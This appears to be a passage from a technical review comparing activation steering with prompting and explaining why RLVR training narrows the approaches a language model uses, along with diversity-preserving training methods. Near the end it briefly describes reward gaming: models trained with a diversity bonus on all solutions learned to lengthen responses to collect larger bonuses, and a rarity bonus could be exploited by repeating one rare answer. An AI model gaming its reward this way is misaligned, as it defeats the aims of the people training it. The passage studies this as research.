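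The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side of the contrast. Many real collections violate this assumption, for example because every prompt opens with the same instruction. The published construction doesn't cover these collections, though the result probably still holds, since a different choice of weights could handle them.

### Searching for a matching prompt

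Nobody can check every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tried several search methods on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used two steering vectors, one for a persona and one for whether the model declines a request, with ten prompts for each.

One search used Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts from activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. The method recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token, for every model and prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and running that prompt gave the unsteered answer.

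This method covers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, the researchers put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. In Llama-3.2-1B, 32 or 64 examples brought out the behaviour, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. The examples and the vector apparently produced similar behaviour through different internal processes.

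In another test, Mishra and colleagues put the steered model's answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce the same text without the same activations, although this prompt could only be written with the text already in hand. They say their result shows that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but that goes further than the theorem, which concerns only activations.

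### How much an exact match matters

By the same strict standard, the prompts "use geometry" and "solve this geometrically" don't match either, though they ask for the same thing. It would be more useful to know whether a prompt can come close enough to a steered activation to have the same effect, but Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

For at least one simple behaviour, a prompt can work nearly as well as a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found short strings of text that imitate an "answer in German" vector. In one model, the strings produced German answers to 86.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 90 per cent for the vector itself. In another model, the strings produced German answers to 96.7 per cent.

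An unusual internal state also doesn't necessarily change the model's method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations outside the range a model normally produces. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. In other cases it activates normally dormant pathways, which can produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains.

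Pushing activations outside their normal range may even be a disadvantage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activation along a curve fitted to the model's activations shifted the answer smoothly from one day to the next. Moving it in a straight line, as an ordinary steering vector does, took the outputs far from their usual pattern.

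### What is possible and what is probable

Steering doesn't make it possible for a model to write anything that it could not have written before. The last step of the computation gives every token a probability proportional to exp(z/T), which is always above zero. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out the probability of a whole response as a product, which has the same form with and without steering:

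P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all earlier ones)

When a model samples from its full vocabulary, every token has a positive probability, so every sequence of tokens does too. An unsteered model therefore has some chance of writing any solution that a steered model writes. This doesn't hold if the sampling rule excludes the least likely tokens or always picks the most likely one.

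The change in probability can still matter a great deal. Suppose a geometric solution depends on three choices of token, each with a probability of 0.1, and steering raises each probability to 0.5. The chance that a single run takes this route rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8. Over eight runs, the chance that at least one takes it rises from 0.8 to 66 per cent.

Like steering, a prompt such as "Use geometry" makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. In their effect on the text a model can write, steering and prompting differ in which probabilities they change and by how much.

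Steering raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. In an early experiment with a steering vector for weddings, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) compared token probabilities with and without steering on 500 web documents. The largest increases were mostly for words related to weddings, while the largest decreases were smaller and had no obvious theme.

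*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that as steering strength increases, the probabilities of the target tokens keep rising while those of unrelated tokens shrink. Beyond a certain range, nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens. This is a particular problem when the goal is variety, because runs that choose from the same few tokens will resemble one another.

A steering vector also can't produce every possible set of token probabilities. If it acts just before the model calculates its token scores, it has only as many adjustable numbers as the activation, often a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens. Raising the score of "triangle" therefore also changes the scores of many other words.

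### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples in a prompt and steering vectors both change a model's belief in a concept. By belief they mean the probability the model gives to the concept, such as a certain persona, as opposed to its absence. In Bayesian reasoning, a belief combines a prior, held before seeing any evidence, with the evidence itself. If both are expressed as logarithms of odds, they simply add up:

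log odds of the concept = b + a·m + γNˢ

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues estimate b, a, γ and s from the model's answers. The exponent s is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, which is why they describe it as a change in the prior.

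Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to bring the log odds to zero, a probability of 50 per cent. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16 examples, and a vector that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. With 16 examples, the first vector raises the probability from 12 to 50 per cent. With no examples, the log odds are so low that the same vector hardly changes the probability.

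Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they showed the model statements from a set of 1,000 and asked whether it would say them. The prompts included up to 128 example answers in character. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the average answers at others, and the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at r = .98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become the more likely one (r = .97). Results were similar on a task with swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

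These correlations are impressive, but many of the predicted strengths presumably lay between strengths used to fit the formula, where any smooth S-shaped curve would predict well. The formula describes average behaviour at moderate strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. It also covers only concepts with two sides. A mathematics problem may have four or five workable approaches, and making one more likely doesn't determine how likely each of the others becomes.

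The belief account is compatible with the theorem about unreachable activations. Different combinations of examples and steering can add up to the same log odds, and so to the same answers, even though the activations differ. Mishra and colleagues themselves call the account a useful abstraction and object only to treating prompting and steering as equivalent inside the model.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

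An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined whether prompts do the same. They took a response written under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and ran it through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's push. It was strong at some tokens, such as those that end sentences or come where the response could go either way, and close to zero at many others.

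Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns to vary the push in the same way:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

As before, h is the activation and α is the overall strength. The vector z sets the direction, and λ(h) sets how strongly to push at this token. If w·h + c is negative, the method applies no steering at that token. Training adjusts z, w and c either to make the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces, or to make the model more likely to write the prompted response.

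Heyman and Vandeputte tested PSR on three undesirable traits, including sycophancy. A language model rated how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100. For fairness, they compared the methods at the strength where their answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector with constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
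| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors with constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was steered, varying the steering strength by token raised the score by 9 to 25 points. When every layer was steered, it made little difference, and one model did slightly better with constant strength. So more of the improvement over an averaged vector comes from training the vectors and applying them throughout the model than from varying the strength by token.

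The results were less favourable to steering on 12 types of formatting instruction. The table shows the percentage of instructions the models followed:

| Model | Prompt | Best version of PSR | Prompt and one-layer PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Five of the 12 instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections to write. A prompt can state that number, but a vector for "write in sections" doesn't contain it. Without these five types, the all-layer version of PSR did better than prompting in three of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that prompting remains stronger for complex instructions. An instruction to use the right triangle that a line forms with the axes is complex in this way, because it specifies the objects as well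 as the general method.

Combining prompting and steering worked much better than either alone, though it lowered coherence by up to 6 points. Evidently, even a clear prompt can leave room for improvement.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely PSR imitates a prompt inside Llama-3.2-3B, using sycophancy as the example. From layer 10 onwards, all-layer PSR produced activations closer to the original prompt's than an equivalent prompt did. This doesn't show that a prompt can imitate any given steering vector equally closely.

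### Replacing a prompt token with a steered one

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) identifies conditions under which steering a token has exactly the same effect on one attention head as adding a token to the prompt. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it reads. Each value's weight depends on how well the token's key, another vector, matches the head's query, a vector computed from the token being processed.

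Suppose the last token of a problem has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. For simplicity, each value here is a single number. Together the two tokens have a weight of 4 and an average value of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. If steering gives the original token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, the head's output is the same as if the prompt token were there. The required vector is

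r = share × (prompt token's activation − original token's activation) + c·z

The prompt token's share of the combined weight is 3/4 here, which moves the value from 2 to 5. The direction z changes the token's weight but not its value, and c sets the weight to 4. An exact match is possible whenever such a direction exists.

The result holds for one head while everything else stays fixed. A vector that suits one head may not suit the others in its layer. Steering also changes the input to later layers, and the right vector depends on the head's current query. In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow as the researchers added more prompt tokens or steered more positions. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, which concerns whole activations. The result also runs in the opposite direction from the theorem, since it starts from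 a prompt and finds a matching vector.

A prompt acts only through the start of the text, so Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could work the same way. Their method, prefix steering, changes the activation only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They tried it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

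Short interventions often kept much of the effect of steering at every token, with less harm to accuracy. They even affected the format of final answers, which the model wrote long after the steering had stopped. The format tests used 400 problems and allowed up to 4,096 tokens per solution. Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the influence persisted in the model's activations or through the words the model had already written.

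Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering did better on refusals and on giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models habitually box their answers, so a prompt alone may be too weak to make them use plain text.

### Choosing between a prompt and a vector

None of these studies counted different approaches to a mathematics problem, so any rule for choosing between prompting and steering is an extrapolation from results on personas, formats and short answers. If someone can describe the approach, a prompt is the tool to try first, because it can include details such as which triangle to draw.

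Steering is worth trying when the model keeps returning to its usual approach despite a clear instruction. Keeping the instruction and adding a vector is the better choice, because the combination did best in the formatting tests. Moderate steering at the last prompt token is a sensible first attempt, since it acts before the model has begun to follow an approach and seems to harm accuracy less than continuous steering. Steering may also help when a behaviour is easier to demonstrate with contrasting examples than to describe, or when the aim is to make parallel runs diverge and nobody knows which approaches to ask for.

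If the model attempts the requested approach but keeps getting it wrong, stronger steering is unlikely to help. The model may be unable to carry out the approach, in which case a worked plan from a stronger model or further training is a better option.

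## Why training on correct answers narrows the approaches a model uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual kind of training for reasoning, can make a model better at carrying out the approaches it knows, but it also tends to make the model rely on fewer of them. This happens even though RLVR rewards every correct solution equally.

### One step of training

Suppose a model solves a problem by approach A with probability 0.5 and by approach B with probability 0.2. Both approaches always give the right answer, and the remaining 0.3 goes to wrong answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.7.

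In the simplest model of training, each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score, and the scores become probabilities in the same way as token scores do. A policy-gradient step, the basic update in RLVR, changes each score as follows:

change in score = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, this gives:

| Outcome | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
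|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.560 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.205 |
| Wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 | 0.235 |

Both approaches earn 0.3 more than the average reward, but the model samples A two and a half times as often, so A's score rises two and a half times as much. The ratio of A to B grows from 2.5 to 2.7, which widens A's lead further at the next step. If such small steps continue until only 1 per cent of answers are wrong, A rises to 90 per cent and B falls to 9. Accuracy has then risen from 70 to 99 per cent, while cov@4, the expected number of distinct approaches among four correct solutions, has fallen from 1.73 to 1.32.

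### The ideal result keeps the ratio

Many versions of RLVR subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, taken over the new model's solutions. The probabilities that maximise the average reward minus this penalty have a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

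With β = 1, A rises to 0.617, B rises to 0.247 and wrong answers fall to 0.136. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so the ratio of A to B stays at 2.5 and coverage doesn't change. As β approaches zero, A approaches 0.714 and B approaches 0.286.

The objective therefore does not favor A, so the narrowing must come from how training proceeds, for example from updates that depend on how often the model samples each approach. Without the penalty, any mix of A and B earns the same reward once the model stops giving wrong answers, so the objective does not restore B after training has suppressed it.

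*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse to two biases. One is selection bias, which arises because training can only reinforce solutions that the model samples. The chance that an approach never appears in eight attempts is 0.4 per cent for A, 17 per cent for B and 85 per cent for an approach with a probability of 0.02.

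Reinforcement bias means that more common correct solutions gain more probability. Gai and colleagues prove this for the ideal result above, where A gains 0.117 and B gains 0.047. Both gains are increases of 23 per cent, so reinforcement bias in this sense leaves the shares of the approaches unchanged. Of the two biases, only selection bias can therefore explain a loss of coverage.

### More accurate attempts, fewer problems solved

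A model that concentrates on the solutions it already produces most often should do better on a single attempt and gain less from many. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

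Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically zero. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours. The argument is slightly too strong, because a single success can be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent on a problem has a 4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72 per cent.

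Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which solutions get lost. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, on Countdown puzzles, for which a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 59.6 to 38.5 per cent. The share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34 to 11 per cent. A GRPO run on a related model showed the same pattern.

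Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". When the trained model rarely used an opening, it completed a solution in that group 1.8 per cent of the time, but this rose to 21.2 per cent when they supplied the opening. With the same help, the step-50 model completed 11.3 per cent, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but had nearly stopped it from starting them.

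The probabilities of the tokens in valid solutions support the same conclusion, since they fell far more before the first arithmetic operation than after it. Prompts that suggested other methods didn't restore the variety. Blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 with those from training step 50 did increase the share of solutions found by 37 per cent, without lowering pass@1.

Different Countdown solutions don't always use different approaches. But the distance problem also has an early choice between "Substitute" and "Draw", so a trained model might likewise be able to finish a geometric solution even if it no longer starts one on its own.

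### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. Chen and colleagues trace the second view to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who took the fall in pass@k at large k as evidence that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's.

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k doesn't, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the model could already find. If the model begins to solve problems that it previously failed with the same number of attempts, its abilities have grown. Standard training makes this growth harder to achieve, because a problem with no successful attempts provides no correct solution to reinforce.

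Chen and colleagues respond that the overall figure combines gains and losses. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. There were no correct solutions to reward, so the training presumably worked by making the failed ones less likely. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 0.2 per cent of the time will fail all 256 attempts 60 per cent of the time.

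The two views also overlap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of completing each step. If each of 20 steps succeeds half the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. A model can therefore begin to solve new problems just by becoming more reliable at familiar steps.

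Evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose scores for reasoning were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new abilities. But Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few words can activate features thought to represent reasoning, so some of the 13 may reflect a change in vocabulary.

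The most recent study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026), found evidence for sharpening. It followed a model through 13 checkpoints as pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Probes for three kinds of planted reasoning error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint (guessing scores 0.5). A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (0.93) but hardly at all in the reasoning steps.

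Bangera and Gupta also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, and they take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting figure supports their claim, but the rise doesn't, because sharpening alone would normally leave pass@256 flat or lower it. The constant probe scores show only that the model's representation of errors didn't improve.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. It also concludes that findings often conflict because base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

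### Training only steering vectors

If RLVR mainly sharpens existing abilities, a very small change to the model should reproduce much of its effect. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested this by freezing all of a model's weights and using reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means adjusting about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. The table shows accuracy after training and testing on MATH:

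| Model | Before training | Steering vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The vectors recovered at least 80 per cent of the gain from full training in every row. Part of that gain probably came from learning to put answers in a box, because only boxed answers counted and two of the models started near zero.

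Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features. That is plausible but unproven, since later layers might combine the added vector with other information in new ways.

Their follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used larger training and test sets. At a sampling temperature of 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 per cent on six tests before training, 42.9 per cent with trained vectors and 43.8 per cent after full training. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 11.7, 25.8 and 26.4 per cent.

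Much of this improvement doesn't require training. The original models scored 24.8 and 21.5 per cent when they always chose the most likely token. Removing the randomness, which directly sharpens the output distribution, therefore provides about a third of the gain from full training for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. Neither study measured diversity, so it is unknown whether training only vectors narrows a model's approaches as much as training all its weights.

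### Paying more for unlikely solutions

If training favours solutions that are already common, a natural remedy is to reward rare ones more. The simplest version, an entropy bonus, does this for all solutions, right or wrong. Gai and colleagues found that its effect depends on how many correct solutions the problems have:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
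| Logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

A bonus for rare wrong answers helps nobody, so their method, differential smoothing, treats right and wrong solutions differently:

correct solution: adjusted reward = reward − γ₁ log(probability)

wrong solution: adjusted reward = reward + γ₂ log(probability)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so an unlikely correct solution gets a larger bonus and an unlikely wrong one gets a larger penalty. In the ideal result with a KL penalty, the probability of each correct solution is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 − γ₁/β. If γ₁ is half of β, the ratio of A to B falls from 2.5 to 1.6. If γ₁ equals β, A and B become equally likely.

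In practice, the method adds these terms to GRPO's comparison with the group average. On mathematics tests, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the base model at much larger numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Change in pass@k with GRPO | With differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
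| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Differential smoothing outperformed the base model throughout, although GRPO did slightly better than differential smoothing at 64 attempts. GRPO fell behind the base model only somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, so a test with a few hundred attempts could have missed this.

The method's weakness is that the bonus depends on the probability of a solution's exact text, so an algebraic solution in unusual words can receive as large a bonus as a geometric one. The bonus may also reward length, because longer solutions multiply out to lower probabilities as more tokens are included. Gai and colleagues measure diversity by pass@k and don't count approaches.

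### Adding a term for spread

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, build diversity into the objective itself. Their framework, Distributional Creative Reasoning, chooses the probabilities of all possible solutions to maximise

average reward + λ(αH − bQ) − β × KL divergence from the original model

H is the entropy of the probabilities, and λ, α, b and β are weights. Q is the sum of k(i, j)pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of solutions, where k(i, j) measures how similar solutions i and j are.

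Suppose a model can write an algebraic solution in two wordings and a geometric solution in one. Entropy is highest when each of the three solutions has a probability of one third, which gives algebra two thirds. If k is 1 for solutions that share an approach and 0 otherwise, Q is lowest when algebra and geometry each have a probability of one half.

The diversity term is concave, so a mixture of two sets of probabilities scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. When the objective includes some entropy, it has a single best solution, which gives every text a positive probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that an idealised form of training reaches this solution.

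They also predict what happens to two correct solutions, A and B, when the diversity term is missing:

| Method | How it trains | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | On the model's own correct solutions | The more common solution takes over |
| GRPO | On rewards relative to the group average | The ratio has no preferred direction but drifts with random sampling until few solutions remain |
| DPO | On pairs of preferred and rejected answers | The probabilities become more equal, even if the solutions are rewordings of each other |

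The prediction for GRPO differs from the worked example, in which A's probability steadily grew relative to B's, because the two use different mathematical models of a training step. In the paper's model, the proportional growth of a solution's probability depends only on its reward, so A and B grow at the same rate. In the worked example, it also depends on how common the solution already is, much as it does in the paper's account of STaR. A real network shares its weights among all its solutions, so it follows neither model exactly.

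The diversity term has a cost. At the optimum, ignoring the KL penalty, the probability of a wrong solution relative to a correct one is

exp(−(1 − s) / ε)

where s is the correct solution's penalty for similarity to others and ε is the total weight on entropy. With ε = 0.2, a wrong solution is 0.7 per cent as likely as a correct one if s is 0, and 8 per cent as likely if s is 0.5. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so this increase could lower accuracy considerably. Raising ε has a similar effect.

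The work is mainly theoretical and treats each complete text as a separate option with its own score. The entropy term can be computed without defining an approach, but it doesn't distinguish a rewording from a new method. The similarity term can, if k rates texts that share an approach as similar. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest basing k on embeddings, but embeddings did poorly at identifying shared approaches when Lee and colleagues tested them.

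### Matching a distribution of rewards

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that methods such as GRPO collapse because they maximise reward. FlowRL instead gives each solution a target probability that grows with its reward, exp(c × reward)/Z. The constant c is 15 in the experiments, and Z, which a small additional network learns, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training reduces the squared mismatch:

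loss = (log Z + log probability − c × reward)²

Under this target, every correct text would be equally likely. The practical version multiplies the target by the original model's probability, which changes the loss to

loss = (log Z + log probability − c × reward − log original probability)²

This target is the same distribution that KL-regularised training with β = 1/c would ideally reach, so any advantage of FlowRL has to come from how it trains the model towards that distribution. The target would keep the ratio of A to B unchanged. However, the final version of FlowRL also divides both log probabilities by the solution's length to keep training stable, so it preserves the ratio only between solutions of equal length.

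FlowRL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 35.6 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for GRPO and 32.0 per cent for PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL reached 48.4 per cent, GRPO 38.3 per cent and PPO 43.3 per cent. The larger model's gain over GRPO may be partly due to a poor baseline, because GRPO lowered that model's score on one test from 27.0 per cent before training to 19.0 per cent. On another test, AMC23, FlowRL did worse than GRPO with both models, by 10 points with the smaller one.

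GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems nearly twice as diverse as those of PPO, the next best method. The ratings covered all responses, correct or not, and FlowRL's accuracy on these problems was below 25 per cent, so most of the diversity was among wrong solutions. In the published example, the GRPO solution applies the same inequality three times and fails, while the FlowRL solution sets two sides of a box equal and solves a cubic equation. This example compares one failed attempt with one successful attempt, so it can't show how many approaches either model uses across correct solutions.

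### Moving the randomness to a plan

Random choices between tokens often produce only a different wording, such as "so" instead of "therefore". Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaDi-RL*, therefore have the model choose a plan at random before it writes any text. The plan is a block of vectors (for example, 64 of them) that represents a whole line of reasoning:

1. A diffusion process starts from random noise and refines it into a plan in about ten steps. It produces several plans for each problem and pushes nearby ones apart during the early steps.
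2. The model writes several solutions from each plan.
3. The average reward of a plan's solutions becomes the reward of the plan, and GRPO compares the plans.
4. A second GRPO comparison ranks the solutions within each plan.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the two comparisons. Each plan is judged by the average result of its solutions, so one badly written solution counts less against a good plan. For example, if one plan leads to three right answers out of four and another to one out of four, training favours the first, even though both sometimes fail.

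On programming tests, LaDi-RL reached a pass@1 of 77.1 per cent, compared with 67.7 for GRPO. Its pass@128 was 86.1 per cent, while GRPO's was 73.2, below the base model's 76.4. GPT-5 classified 52 per cent of LaDi-RL's solutions as using distinct strategies, compared with 18 per cent for GRPO and 29 per cent for the base model. Removing the force that pushes plans apart lowered LaDi-RL's pass@1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points on three programming tests.

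Judged diversity doesn't seem to depend on whether the solutions are correct. A version that generated plans in a simpler way scored 40 per cent for distinct strategies, higher than the base model, but solved only 35 per cent of the problems.

LaDi-RL also needs a separate stage of training before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to turn short written solutions into plans and plans back into text. On mathematics, this stage accounts for most of LaDi-RL's advantage over GRPO. LaDi-RL averaged 43.5 per cent on six tests and GRPO 37.7 per cent, but their scores before reinforcement learning were already 41.0 and 35.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning added 2.4 points with plans and 2.0 without. The benefit of plans was clearer on programming, where reinforcement learning added 11.5 points with them and 7.1 without.

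## Training with a reward for different solutions

Ordinary RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward, so one way to keep a model using several approaches is to add a reward for solutions that differ from each other. The training program has to calculate this reward for thousands of solutions, so it needs an automatic rule for deciding whether two solutions differ. Some methods compare only the final answers, while others have a language model sort the solutions by approach.

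### Final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count two solutions as different only if they end in different answers. The number of possible texts is practically unlimited, but their untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. They also found that ordinary training reduced the variety of answers to questions the model had not yet solved. The model had produced no correct solutions to those questions for training to reward, so the drop in variety must have spread from questions it had already solved.

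Their first method gives a bonus for rare answers:

bonus = 1 / √(number of times the model has given this answer to this question)

The bonus applies to the reasoning tokens but not the final answer, because the model could otherwise earn it just by changing the last number. The bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test scores. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer that has appeared once earns 0.5, one that has appeared four times earns nothing, and one that has appeared 100 times loses 0.4. When every solution in a group is correct, the method gives no bonus, because a bonus would push the model away from the right answer.

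A model could still maximise this bonus by writing eight copies of one rare answer. A second method, batch exploration, therefore penalises repetition within the group. If five of eight solutions give the answer 5, two give 7 and one gives 12, the penalty is 4/8 for each solution that gives 5, 1/8 for each that gives 7 and 0 for the one that gives 12.

Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base with three seeds each. Both did better than GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32. The table shows where the variety went, as the average number of different answers in a group of eight:

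| Training | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Bonus for rare answers, minus a constant | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Penalty for repetition | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The only clear increase is on unsolved questions, where every answer so far is wrong. That may help the model find the right answer, but the penalty can't reward a second approach to a problem the model already solves. For example, it treats an algebraic solution and a geometric one as repeats when both give a distance of 5.

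The theory behind the method makes the same simplification by treating all reasoning paths to one answer as interchangeable. Song and colleagues consider a learner that chooses among K paths leading to only m answers. If trying one path reveals nothing about the others, the loss from searching for the best answer can grow with K. Under the simplification, trying one path identifies every other path to the same answer, and the total loss over T attempts grows only as √(mT log T).

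### Words and equations

DIVER compares the solutions themselves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, add a bonus to the reward of each correct solution:

adjusted reward = 1 + λ × min(d, cap)

Wrong solutions still receive 0. The weight λ shrinks during training, so the model explores more at the start. The difference d is either textual diversity or equation diversity. Textual diversity is 1 minus a solution's average BLEU overlap with the others in its group. Equation diversity is the share of its equations that no other solution in the group contains. For example, if two of a solution's five equations appear in no other solution in the group, its equation diversity is 0.4.

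Limiting the bonus to correct solutions was essential. When Hu and colleagues gave it to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, the model learned to write much longer responses because these earned larger bonuses, and its test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped responses from getting longer but did not restore accuracy.

They also present a flawed proof that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof uses potential-based shaping, in which small rewards along the way cancel out over a whole solution. Here, those rewards add up to the diversity of the finished text, which differs between solutions. To favour variety, the bonus has to change which policies are best, and it does. A model that always writes the same correct solution is optimal under the original reward but not under the new one.

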